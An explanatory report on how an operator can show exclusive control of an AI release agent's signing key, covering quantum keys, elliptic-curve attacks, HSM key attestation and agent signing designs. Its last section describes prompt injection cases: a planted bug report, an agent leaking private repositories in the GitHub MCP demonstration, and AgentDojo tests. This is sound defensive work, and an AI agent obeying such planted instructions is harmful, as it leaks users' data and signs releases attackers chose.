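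The scheme's security rests on the assumption that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is hard. Cryptographers consider this assumption far more standard than obfuscation. Checking a certificate requires a secret, however, so the firm could check one itself but could not let its customers do the same. The key and the signatures also grow with every message. In an alternative version, Bob returns the quantum key itself and Alice tests it.

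### How large the keys are and what would hold them

Cryptographers measure the size of such keys against a security level $\lambda$, chosen so that any attack takes at least about $2^\lambda$ steps. The earlier one-shot construction needed on the order of $\lambda^3$ qubits, because it used a separate state of about $\lambda^2$ qubits for each of the $\lambda$ bits in a message. Shmueli and Zhandry reduced this to the order of $\lambda$. No construction can improve on that order, because an attacker can find a smaller key by brute force.

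This work gives no concrete number of qubits. With $\lambda = 128$ and constant factors ignored, the old size is about 2.1 million qubits and the new one is 128, but the real figures would be unknown multiples of these. The proof for the smallest size assumes an oracle, an idealised public program that everybody can run but nobody can look inside. Without the oracle, the size is on the order of $\lambda$ or $\lambda^2$ (16,384 on the same rough scale), depending on which computational assumptions one accepts. A 2026 paper has since subsumed this work.

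These are error-free qubits, and a real machine would need many physical qubits for each one. The operator would need a quantum computer to generate the key and sign with it, plus a memory that preserves the state between releases, perhaps for weeks. Quantum states decay quickly, and Shmueli and Zhandry expect long-term storage to remain harder and more expensive than the short-term memory a quantum computer uses while running.

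Moving the agent to a new machine would also be awkward, because the firm couldn't just send the file. It could teleport the quantum state, but the two machines would have to share entangled particles in advance. Liu and colleagues describe a neater method for their own quantum tokens that needs only classical messages. The new machine generates a fresh token, and the old machine uses up its token to authorise the new one.

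Such keys are not close to practical use, and no relying party can reasonably ask an operator for one. Liu and colleagues prove the security of their programs only relative to an oracle and leave constructions without one to future work. Quantum key distribution, the most mature quantum technique in cryptography, already works over 1,000 km of optical fibre, according to Bozzio and colleagues. But its receivers can measure each signal as it arrives, whereas a signing key has to survive in storage.

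### Computing a key without copying it

So far the thief has needed access to the signing key, or at least to the machine that holds it. But the firm published its public key in January, and anyone who could compute the signing key from it would not need that access. If someone did, the firm would lose exclusive control of the key even though the HSM's seals were intact, its logs were clean, and its report that the key had never left the device was true. Every method of showing custody assumes that nobody can do this computation.

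For many current signatures, this computation is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The signing key is a number $m$, and the public key is the point $[m]P$, which is a published point $P$ added to itself $m$ times. Computing $[m]P$ from $m$ is quick. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) estimates that recovering $m$ from $[m]P$ takes around $\sqrt{p}$ additions with the best general method for classical computers, where $p$ is the size of the number system underlying the curve. For P-256, a widely used standard curve, this is roughly $2^{128}$ additions. That figure is for the best attack known at the time, and nobody had proved that a faster one was impossible.

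A signature scheme can suddenly stop protecting its private keys. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and that anybody can confirm it by running the code and watching it recover keys and sign chosen messages. An operator using that weaker version could have lost control of a key despite guarding it perfectly.

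On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving the replacement of their own cryptography up to the first half of 2027, and will replace critical systems earlier.

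The statement names no algorithm and gives no estimate of the resources an attack would need. It leaves open whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, and whether an attacker could recover a private key. Access to the findings is restricted, and the methods are not being published. An operator therefore can't tell from the statement whether its signing key is at risk.

Other organisations have acted on guesses. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states could now break at least one widely deployed system, although nobody has told Mozilla the details. Mozilla mostly verifies Firefox updates with the larger curve P-384 and with RSA-4096, and believes neither is at immediate risk. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' keys on P-256 from 15 March 2027. *Google,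 Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that several cryptographers also suspect P-256. One of those quoted, Nadim Kobeissi, thinks the discoveries have partially weakened a family of curves, but sees no sign that the browser makers believe in a practical break today.

Published mathematics points the same way without settling the matter. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an October 2026 preprint from Bochum by Akshima, Kiltz and others. It contains a classical algorithm that computes keys on curves over $b$-bit prime fields in expected time

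$$2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$$

For large enough $b$, this beats every earlier general method. At $b = 256$, the number of steps depends heavily on the constant hidden in the $O$. If the constant is 1 (with logarithms to base 2), the formula gives about $2^{152}$ steps, slower than the old method. If it is one half, the formula gives about $2^{76}$, which is expensive but plausible for a state. The preprint gives no concrete estimate of the computation needed for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

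The constants can be enormous. The Bochum work builds on the October refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) examined one of the algorithms in OpenAI's version. For puzzles of bounded density, the proof guarantees an advantage over brute force only once the size of the puzzle is a number with more than 300 million digits. This algorithm may still perform better than the proof guarantees, and a better one may exist.

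Quantum computers threaten the same keys in a better understood way. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* that a fault-tolerant machine with 20,000 qubits could compute a key on the curve secp256k1 in that time. They work for IonQ, which sells quantum computers, and their estimate assumes an architecture the company has proposed.

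For a long run, an operator can reduce its dependence on any single mathematical problem by signing each release with two keys of different types. If customers' software requires both signatures, an attacker who computes only one of the keys cannot forge a release. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which more than 20 cryptographers formed in late November, encourages such hybrids, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. One reason is that the post-quantum replacements are also open to doubt. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than those in use, but it lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the structured lattices on which ML-DSA relies.

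Two signatures on a release do not protect the keys inside the hardware. Anybody who computed a manufacturer's key could forge evidence about any device of that make. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told owners of national security systems to prioritise quantum-resistant hardware roots of trust. Roots of trust are the built-in keys and code on which a device's evidence depends, and they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

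## Hardware evidence that a key cannot be exported

If a customer can't tell from the firm's messages whether anyone has copied the firm's key, the customer can ask for a report from the device that holds it. A hardware security module (HSM) can sign a statement about where a key came from and whether it can be exported, which is called key attestation. Manufacturers each do this differently, and *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format. It is a working draft of the IETF's remote attestation group (version 07, July 2026), and details may still change.

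### From the factory to the verdict

The manufacturer normally equips each device with an attestation key, which the device uses only to sign evidence. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can tell the device from a counterfeit. The certificate must label the key as an attestation key, because otherwise a verifier might mistake a signature by another certified key for evidence.

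The owner of a device may replace the manufacturer's certificate with its own during installation. This is convenient inside a company, but a customer who accepts the operator's certificate is relying on the operator's own claim that the key cannot be exported, so outsiders should insist on the manufacturer's certificate.

The operator then has the HSM generate a signing key, and the HSM outputs only the public half. When a customer later wants evidence, the exchange goes like this:

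1. The verifier picks a nonce and sends it to the operator's software, which the draft calls the presenter.
2. The presenter passes the nonce to the HSM and lists the keys and claims that it wants in the report.
3. The HSM looks up the current values itself.
4. The HSM signs those values, together with the nonce, using its attestation key.
5. The presenter forwards the signed evidence to the verifier.

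The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to a manufacturer it trusts, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and applies its own policy to the claims. It should not use the HSM's timestamp to judge freshness, because HSM clocks drift and some HSMs are switched off most of the time.

The presenter cannot change a value without invalidating the signature, but it can leave out an unfavorable one by not requesting it. A verifier therefore needs to decide beforehand which claims it requires and reject any record that lacks one.

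The draft makes the nonce optional, mainly to accommodate very simple devices. For example, a token with one fixed key might carry a report that its manufacturer wrote at the factory. That report could describe the design accurately, but it would not change after a theft.

### Four claims about a key

OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023) defines the interface through which most programs use HSMs, and Fiset and colleagues take their four main claims about a key from it:

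- *Extractable* means that the HSM will export the key on request, normally encrypted under another key.
- *Sensitive* means that the key cannot leave the HSM in plaintext.
- *Never-extractable* means that the key has not been extractable at any time in its life.
- *Local* means that the HSM generated the key itself, as opposed to importing it.

The values of "extractable" and "sensitive" describe only a key's current state. According to Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects*, which reproduces an older version of the standard, "extractable" may change only to false and "sensitive" only to true, so an administrator can tighten a key's protection through the interface but not loosen it. An administrator could therefore export a key and then make it non-extractable. The HSM would correctly report that the key is not extractable, even though it had already been exported.

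In that case "never-extractable" would be false. This claim is valuable because it covers the past, which a response to a challenge cannot do. If it is true, and the HSM has worked properly throughout, the key has never been exportable from the HSM. "Local" covers the time before the key was in the HSM, because a device has no record of where an imported key was before it arrived.

### Judging a record line by line

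Suppose the firm had generated its January key inside an HSM on its own premises, and the agent kept using this HSM over the network after moving to the cloud in May. In September, a customer asks for evidence before installing a release. The record below is modelled on a sample in the draft.

| Claim | Value | What the customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The one the customer sent | The HSM signed this record after the customer asked |
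| Hardware model | A known model | The customer can look up its certifications and known flaws |
| Firmware version | 2.1.0, no known flaws | The HSM runs sound firmware now |
| FIPS mode | On, level 3 | The HSM is running under the restrictions of a US government security standard |
| Public key | Same as the one published in January | The record concerns the key that verifies the firm's releases |
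| Extractable | False | The HSM will not export the key |
| Never-extractable | True | It would not have exported the key earlier either |
| Sensitive | True | The HSM will not reveal the key in plaintext, which the two lines above already imply |
| Local | True | The key did not exist anywhere else before it was in this HSM |
| Purpose | Sign | The key's permitted use is signing |
| Signature | Valid, with the manufacturer's certificate | A genuine device produced the record |

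This evidence is about as strong as hardware evidence of this kind gets, and the customer can reasonably accept it. If the HSM worked as designed, nobody exported the key in August or at any other time.

The FIPS line shows only the mode in which the HSM is running. Some devices offer that mode without being certified for it, so the customer has to look up the certificate separately. The firmware line shows only the version installed when the record was made. If the HSM ran a flawed version in August and the firm updated it in September, a record made after the update would not show that version.

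If "never-extractable" is false and everything else in the record is the same, the signature is still valid and the key is still non-extractable today, but the customer should no longer accept the record as evidence of exclusive control. The key was exportable for some time, and no claim shows for how long. The firm may have corrected a wrong setting within a minute of creating the key in January, or it may have changed the setting the day before the customer asked, after a thief had exported the key in August.

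"Sensitive: true" in the altered record doesn't rule out an earlier unencrypted export, because that setting may also have been false earlier. PKCS #11 has a separate attribute for keys that have always been sensitive, but the draft's standard claims don't include it. If the customer could establish that the key had always been sensitive, any exported copy should have been encrypted, and the remaining concern would be who could decrypt it.

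The draft's sample contains a worse key, with "extractable" set to true and "sensitive" set to false. The HSM maker Entrust warns users that keys with this combination have low security.

Fiset and colleagues call their first use case "continuous assurance". An operator or auditor would routinely check the running state of an HSM, for instance to confirm that it has the required firmware. In March the version by Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues (2026) had the same text under the heading "Remote audit of a Hardware Security Module (HSM)". Fiset and colleagues' draft sets no interval between checks and does not link one record to the next, so a verifier has to request evidence repeatedly to get continuous assurance. Two optional claims would help the verifier: the number of times the HSM has started, and how long it has been running since the last start.

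### Tying the report to the key that signs

Evidence that a key is protected is useful only if it describes the key in use. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), an individual proposal to the same IETF group, addresses this problem. In its example, an attacker keeps $K_{bad}$ in ordinary software and has genuine evidence about $K_{good}$, which is inside a TEE. The attacker signs a certificate request with $K_{bad}$ and attaches the evidence for $K_{good}$.

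A certificate issuer that checks these things separately will find a valid signature and a valid report. It may then certify an unprotected key as a protected one. The remedy is to put the public key of the attested key into the evidence and compare it with the public key that verified the request:

$$pk_{\text{evidence}} = pk_{\text{request}}$$

The verifier should compare the numbers that make up the keys, because two programs may encode the same key differently.

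A dishonest firm could try the same trick on its customers by buying an HSM, sending truthful reports about a key inside it, and signing releases with a key stored in a file. Including the public key in the record prevents this. Fiset and colleagues require only an identifier for each key, which can be an arbitrary label, so customers have to demand the public key as well.

Matching public keys does not prove that anyone can use the private key. Fiset and colleagues deliberately left that proof, called proof of possession, out of their format. If the HSM used an operational key to sign evidence, an attacker could submit a message from another protocol as the nonce and get it signed. An auditor may also have permission to inspect a key but not to use it. Reddy and colleagues take the proof from the surrounding protocol, such as the signature on the certificate request. For software, the signature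 on the release could serve the same purpose, although their proposal doesn't cover that case.

They also reject a shortcut for devices that can report on their own software but not on individual keys. In this shortcut, a program hashes a description of the key and gives the hash to the device in place of a nonce. The device signs the hash without checking the description, so a dishonest caller can obtain a genuine signature over false claims. Their proposal requires the attestation key to sign the claims about a key directly, and the attested environment to have generated that key itself.

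A successful check applies only to the time when the evidence was produced. Reddy and colleagues do not guarantee that the key will stay protected, that nobody can later export or migrate it, or that the platform will stay in the same state. The one-way settings in PKCS #11 reduce the risk of later export only while the firmware enforces them.

### Backups, clusters and imported keys

If an HSM fails, a truly non-exportable key inside it is lost, and the firm's updates may depend on that key. Operators therefore have legitimate reasons to keep more than one copy, and a relying party has to distinguish these copies from stolen ones.

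The usual way to back up a signing key is wrapping, in which the HSM encrypts the key under a second key, the wrapping key, and outputs the result. A replacement HSM that has the wrapping key can decrypt the backup internally and continue signing. A thief can't use the backup file without the wrapping key. But a signing key must be extractable to be wrapped, so a careful firm with an encrypted backup has to show "extractable: true", as a careless one might. The customer would then need to know where the wrapping key is and who can use it.

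A cluster is a group of HSMs that hold the same keys, so that one can take over when another fails. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, point out that cloud HSM services synchronise keys between cluster members through mechanisms outside PKCS #11. They consider this acceptable even for keys whose "extractable" setting is false. In this sense, "non-exportable" means that a key cannot leave the cluster, though several devices may hold it at once.

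A thief who could add a device to the cluster would receive the keys without exporting anything. Fiset and colleagues also want their evidence to help prevent this. Before admitting a new HSM, the existing members could check that it is a genuine device from the same manufacturer with suitable firmware. When a key migrates, the receiving HSM could check how the previous one protected it. However, the draft has no standard claim for the number of copies of a key or the members of a cluster. A manufacturer can define extra claims for this, but verifiers will normally ignore claims they don't recognise.

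In January, the firm actually kept its key in a file. Had it imported that file into an HSM during the move in May, the September record would show "local: false". The HSM would have stopped a thief from exporting the key in August, but not from copying it from a disk backup of the old server, which would have left the HSM's record unchanged. Generating a new key inside the HSM would have avoided this problem, but every customer would have had to accept a new public key.

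### How settings let a key leak

An HSM can reveal a protected key even if its hardware has no fault. Focardi and Luccio describe an attack that Jolyon Clulow published in 2003. It requires a key that is sensitive but extractable, and a wrapping key that may also decrypt ordinary data. A program with access to the HSM exports the sensitive key encrypted under the wrapping key, then uses the same wrapping key to decrypt the result. The HSM cannot distinguish a wrapped key from other encrypted data, so it returns the key in plaintext.

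Banning such double roles for any one key is hard because PKCS #11 attaches settings to an entry in the device, not to the key itself. The same key can appear under two entries, perhaps on two devices, with wrapping allowed in one and decryption in the other. The presenter of an attestation also chooses which entries to report, so a record that shows only "extractable: false" does not rule out another entry for the same key with looser settings.

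The standard does offer a defence, an optional setting called "wrap with trusted". A key with this setting can leave the HSM only under a wrapping key that the security officer, a special administrator, has marked as trusted. Focardi and Luccio complain that the standard doesn't explain how to create or manage trusted keys, and they supply five rules:

1. Every important key is either non-extractable from creation or exportable only under trusted keys.
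2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a designated key manager generated it.
3. Trusted keys wrap and unwrap other keys and do nothing else.
4. Trusted keys are themselves non-extractable.
5. The HSM generates trusted keys itself and never imports them.

Focardi and Luccio modelled these rules in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of security or an attack. Tamarin proved that no protected key leaks, for any number of users, keys and sessions. The attacker in the model has an ordinary user account with full access to the interface, roughly like someone who has taken over an agent's server. Focardi and Luccio also showed how to apply the rules on AWS CloudHSM, where one user can let others use a key without letting them change its settings.

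The proof assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow the rules. Its model covers a core part of PKCS #11, with symmetric encryption and key wrapping but no signing operations, and leaves out firmware bugs and physical attacks. The proof concerns only key secrecy, so an attacker with access can still misuse a key that never leaves its device.

Still, this is good evidence that customers learn little from knowing only that a key is in an HSM. Two firms could own the same model of HSM and both report an extractable, sensitive key, although only one of them follows the rules. The draft's standard claims omit "wrap with trusted", so customers could not use them to tell the two firms apart. Several of the rules also cover how people handle a key over its whole life, which a record of current settings can't show. For a release-signing key, the simplest choice is to make it non-extractable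 from creation. It then cannot be exported by wrapping, so the firm has to handle backup with a cluster or a replacement key.

### What different devices can attest

Fiset and colleagues use "HSM" to cover smartcards, USB tokens and TPMs as well as machines in a data centre. These devices differ considerably in what they can report.

| Device | What its evidence can show | Main limitation for an agent's key |
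|---|---|---|
| TPM | That the TPM generated the key and that the key can never move to another TPM; also measurements of the software that started on the machine | It generally uses its own protocols, so the verifier needs separate tools |
| USB security key for logins | The make and model of the device at registration | It is built for logging in, usually with a touch, and not for signing releases |
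| Secure hardware in a phone or laptop | On Android, whether the device generated or imported the key, and whether software, a TEE or a separate chip protects it | Formats and claims differ between makers |
| HSM | Potentially every claim in the September record, plus claims that the manufacturer adds | The meaning depends on settings and cluster membership |
| Cloud key service | Whatever evidence the provider passes on from the HSMs behind the service | The provider controls access to the HSM |

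With a TPM, the operator can tie a key permanently to one machine, which suits an agent that stays there better than one that moves between machines. Phones and laptops are more useful for the key a human uses to approve an agent's actions, as in Ganesan's design.

Security keys for logins show how privacy can limit attestation. Yadav and Seamons (2023), in *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, explain that many devices, 40,000 for example, share one attestation key so that websites cannot use it to track a person. A website can therefore learn the device's model but cannot identify the individual device. Only two of the ten services they examined, Boxcryptor and Dropbox, required attestation.

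With a cloud key service, the provider may be the only party that can request evidence from the HSM. The provider may have good reason to restrict these requests, because a large HSM can hold keys for many unrelated customers. An operator that expects its customers to ask for hardware evidence should check, before choosing a service, whether the provider will supply a signed record for an individual key or only a general statement about its hardware.

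### Keys extracted from certified devices

The verdicts so far assume that the device works as designed, but researchers have repeatedly shown that some devices don't. In 2021 the French security laboratory NinjaLab cloned a Google Titan security key by measuring physical signals its chip gave off while signing. According to Yadav and Seamons, the attack requires possession of the device, ten hours, $12,000 of equipment and specialised expertise. The weakness was in the Titan's NXP chip, so fixing it required newer hardware.

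They expected cheaper methods to follow and cited work by Roth and colleagues, who extracted the firmware of another chip, the Nordic nRF52832, with a setup costing about €5. The cost of an attack evidently depends heavily on the chip.

NinjaLab's EUCLEAK (2024) is more troubling for anyone who relies on certification. It describes a flaw in a cryptographic library by Infineon, whose chips were in the YubiKey 5 series and many other products. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. To exploit it, an attacker needed to open the device and use roughly $11,000 of equipment. Yubico had already replaced the library in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but owners cannot update the firmware of older YubiKeys. The flaw also affected Yubico's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, before version 2.4.0.

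Both of NinjaLab's attacks required physical possession of the device, which is much harder to get than a copy of a file over the network. In the example, a thief would have to get into the room where the firm keeps its HSM, and might have to return the device before anyone missed it. A thief probably wouldn't go to that trouble for an obscure program, but might for one that runs on millions of computers.

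An attacker might also try to extract the attestation key. Yubico warned that someone exploiting EUCLEAK could recover one and use it to pass off a counterfeit as a genuine YubiKey. If thousands of devices share an attestation key, an attacker who extracts it from one device can forge evidence for the whole batch. Once a flaw is public, a relying party can refuse evidence from affected models and firmware versions, which is a good reason to require both details in every record. The relying party should also review records it accepted before the flaw was disclosed, since some of those keys may have been in affected devices.

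## Holding a key while others influence what it signs

Suppose that in August, instead of attacking the firm's HSM, somebody files a bug report against the firm's program and uses its last paragraph to tell any AI agent reading it to add a certain file to the next release. The firm's agent, which reads bug reports as part of its job, adds the file, builds the release and gets the HSM to sign it. If a customer asks for evidence in September, the HSM's record will be accurate and will look just like the good one.

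The firm still has custody of its key, but it has lost *control over signatures*, the condition that the key signs only what the operator wants signed. Exclusive control provides part of this by ruling out outsiders who can log in to the HSM and request signatures, but in the bug report case only the firm's own agent requested them.

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that moving a key into hardware does not prevent this. Once an agent has an open session with a hardware security module (HSM), the HSM cannot distinguish a request that the operator wanted from one that an attacker planted.

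### What attackers copied and what they only misused

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration much like the bug report case. The researchers connected an agent running Claude 4 Opus to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They posted an issue containing hidden instructions in the public repository, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent opened the private repositories and copied what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a proposed code change that anybody could read.

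The agent used its own access, which covered the private repositories, and nobody copied a credential. By default, the software asks the user to confirm each action, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the server had worked correctly. The credential was an access token, but an agent with a signing key can be misled in the same way.

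In August 2025 attackers copied a credential from the makers of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. The company's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, traces the theft to a proposed code change whose title contained shell commands. An automated check on Nx's repository ran the commands, which gave the attackers enough access to put their own script into Nx's publishing pipeline and start the pipeline. The script sent them the token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They used it to publish malicious versions of Nx from outside the pipeline, and these stayed available for four hours. These versions lacked provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built a package, so Nx knew they had come from somewhere else, but npm lets people install packages without provenance.

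The malicious packages searched users' machines for more credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, and it counts each repository as one compromised machine. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. The malware also tried to use AI tools for the search on 366 of the machines, but only 95 produced the requested list, apparently because many of the tools refused.

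Nx has since stopped using publishing tokens. The registry now accepts releases directly from Nx's pipeline, and a person has to approve each release with a second login factor. The approval matters as much as removing the token, because the attackers had been able to start the pipeline with their own script. Without the approval, they could probably have published through it even with no token to steal.

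In February 2025, attackers stole funds from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing a token or a key. Bybit kept the funds in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and at least three people had to approve each transfer through a web page run by another company, Safe. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that investigators found somebody had planted malicious code in Safe's cloud storage. The code disappeared two minutes after the theft.

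Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but according to NCC Group they were giving the attackers control of the contract that held the money. CertiK reports that Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said the web page had disguised the transaction. According to Communications of the ACM, the signers approved it without checking the full details on their hardware device. The keys were never copied, and requiring several signatures helped little because all the signers relied on the same web page.

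The largest of these thefts, and the one whose details are least settled, took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blames the group behind the Bybit theft. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial findings. In September the attackers posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and got an employee to download a malicious coding assignment. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the devices of two engineers, one of whom had permission to deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy their own container, which included a script that launched the theft.

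The Standard's *Crypto platform Binance confirms 'complex' $6.3 bn hack* (2026) quotes Binance as having found "no evidence of any private key leaks from wallets". Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs likewise concludes that Binance's own signing system signed the transfers for the attackers, based on ordinary signed transfers across nine blockchains. But a thief with copies of all the keys could have made the same transfers, so Binance's account of the container, though still preliminary, is stronger evidence that nobody copied them. Binance has hired outside firms to audit its systems, but Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) reports that Binance has given no completion date.

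| Incident | Did the attackers copy a credential? | What they influenced |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration, May 2025 | No | An agent, through a public issue |
| Nx, August 2025 | Yes: the publishing token, then thousands of users' credentials | A publishing pipeline, through the title of a code change |
| Bybit, February 2025 | No | Human signers, through an altered web page |
| Binance, October 2026 | They stole deployment credentials, but apparently no wallet keys | A signing system, through a container they deployed |

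Key attestation would have addressed the copying at Nx if npm had required signatures from a non-exportable key. At Bybit, and probably at Binance, an attestation that nobody could export the keys could have been true before, during and after the theft.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is meant to limit what a hijacked agent can get signed. It treats the model, and every program the model starts, as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, manages the keys and decides whether to sign. The design has a key for the human approver, a key for the agent at each service, a key that signs the records, and a key that identifies the authenticator itself and lasts as long as the machine.

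A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent runtime registers with a service, which sends a nonce. The authenticator generates a key for that service alone, inside secure hardware, and attests to how the hardware protects it.
2. A human reads a plain-language draft of a *mandate*, a statement of what the agent may do with this key, and signs it with a passkey, the kind of key that people use to log in with a fingerprint or PIN.
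3. When the agent later asks to do something, the runtime supplies the destination, which it takes from the live encrypted connection. The model cannot choose what goes in that field.
4. The authenticator compares the request with the mandate and refuses anything outside it.
5. If the mandate requires fresh approval for this kind of action, the authenticator sends a summary to the human's device. The human's signature covers a hash of this one request, so nobody can reuse it for another.
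6. The authenticator signs. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the agent's key.

The mandate names the agent's key, an expiry date, the services and actions the mandate covers, and the actions that need fresh approval. It also sets a minimum assurance level and specifies whether the agent may delegate. If it may, the second agent's mandate can be no broader than the first agent's.

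Step 3 gives agents a protection that browsers already give people who use passkeys. A person fooled by a fake banking site can't use their bank passkey there, because the browser supplies the site's real address. Similarly, if injected text sends an agent to an attacker's server, the agent has no key for that server, and any signature the attacker captures there is useless elsewhere.

The assurance levels mostly concern where the key is. Level 1 means a keystore without hardware isolation, or only a cloud provider's identity for the program. Level 2 adds dedicated hardware, such as a TPM, but leaves the software around it exposed, so malware can still try to get signatures. Only level 3, which requires a TEE, also covers the agent's code and the runtime.

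Nobody has built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements. Ganesan expects it would have contained the GitHub attack by limiting the agent to named repositories, and would have blocked the theft of Nx users' credentials because none would have been on disk. He presents these as qualitative judgements.

He also lists the design's limits. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it launched, but most desktop operating systems can't attest which program made a request, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Frequent approval requests may train people to approve without reading, though nobody has studied this for his design. His security argument is informal and doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or a compromised identity provider, the service that manages a company's logins. The whole design also depends on the hardware makers'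 and cloud providers' attestation keys.

A passkey signs a hash, which no human can read, so the approver has to trust the software that displays the summary, as Bybit's signers did. Mandates restrict the kind of action much better than its content. If the firm's mandate allows its agent to publish releases of one program, the release with the planted file is within the mandate, and a human asked "Publish version 4.2?" will probably say yes. Ganesan acknowledges that injected text can still make an agent misuse any service the mandate permits.

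### Testing a keystore that checks requests

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, did build a prototype, and they check the content itself where they can. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator computes a hash $h$ of the document it wants signed and registers it through a channel that the agent cannot use. When the agent later submits a document $m$, the system signs only if

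$$\mathrm{SHA256}(m) = h$$

Injected text may persuade the agent to submit a different document, but its hash won't match.

This works only if the document already exists. An operator who has approved an exact code change can register its hash, but one who asks an agent to find and fix a bug has nothing to register yet. In that case, a second language model compares the operator's original instruction with details of the signing request, such as the file name, and can reject obvious mismatches before the prototype asks a human. The prototype also limits which tools the agent may use and how many signatures it can request in a session.

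For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio used attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They told three models to obey everything they read, then ran each model through 12 attack scenarios four times. Of the 144 attacks, 18.1% succeeded without the protections, and none succeeded when the protections were on and the right hash had been registered in advance. They left a fourth model out of the total because it resisted almost every attack even without the protections.

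The unprotected runs are more informative than the zero in the protected runs, because a hash comparison should produce roughly that result. In attacks meant to get a different document signed, the unprotected agent's key was already in a keystore, and only the additional checks were off. These attacks succeeded in 22% of 72 attempts. In attacks meant to read out the key, the unprotected agent had an ordinary key file and revealed the key in 22% of 36 attempts. With the keystore, it had no file to read. The keystore therefore prevented theft of the key but not its misuse.

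They then put the malicious instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools, as a compromised tool provider could. The table covers the two models that followed these instructions.

| What stood between the agent and the key | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hash registered in advance | 89–100% | 0% |
| A human's approval | 87–100% | 0% |
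| The second model, when the wrong file had an unrelated name | 90% | 0% |
| The second model, when the wrong file had a plausible name | 73–77% | 67–80% |

The last two rows differ only in the name of the wrong file. The operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt". The second model rejected "appendix_b.txt" every time but never rejected "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" in 60 attempts. Sambrook and Sovio therefore treat the second model as a way to spare humans some interruptions and do not rely on it for security.

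The zero for human approval also needs a caveat, because no person reviewed those requests. The system blocked them when nobody answered in time, but it approved such requests automatically in the tests of legitimate work. The result shows that the requests reached the point where a human would decide. A person could then approve a malicious request, as Bybit's signers did.

Most of the tests used SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM. The prototype also ran on a real TPM, though Sambrook and Sovio didn't repeat the attacks there. The TPM took about a third of a second per signature. When 20 agents signed at once, 67 of 100 requests failed because sessions expired while requests waited. These limits would hardly matter for an agent that signs one release a week, but they would rule out this kind of chip for a busy group of agents that share it.

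Sambrook and Sovio warn that Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, can be set up to sign with a hardware key directly. If the agent can run Git on a machine where the protected key is available this way, it can get signatures without passing any of the checks. They therefore insist on separate keys for the checked route and for direct signing through Git. The warning applies more widely, because a relying party that learns about the checks on one route to a key still needs to know whether there is another route.

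### What this adds to a custody attestation

A custody attestation should therefore describe how requests reach the key, as well as where the key is. For customers of the release agent, it would cover:

- every program and account that can request a signature, by any route;
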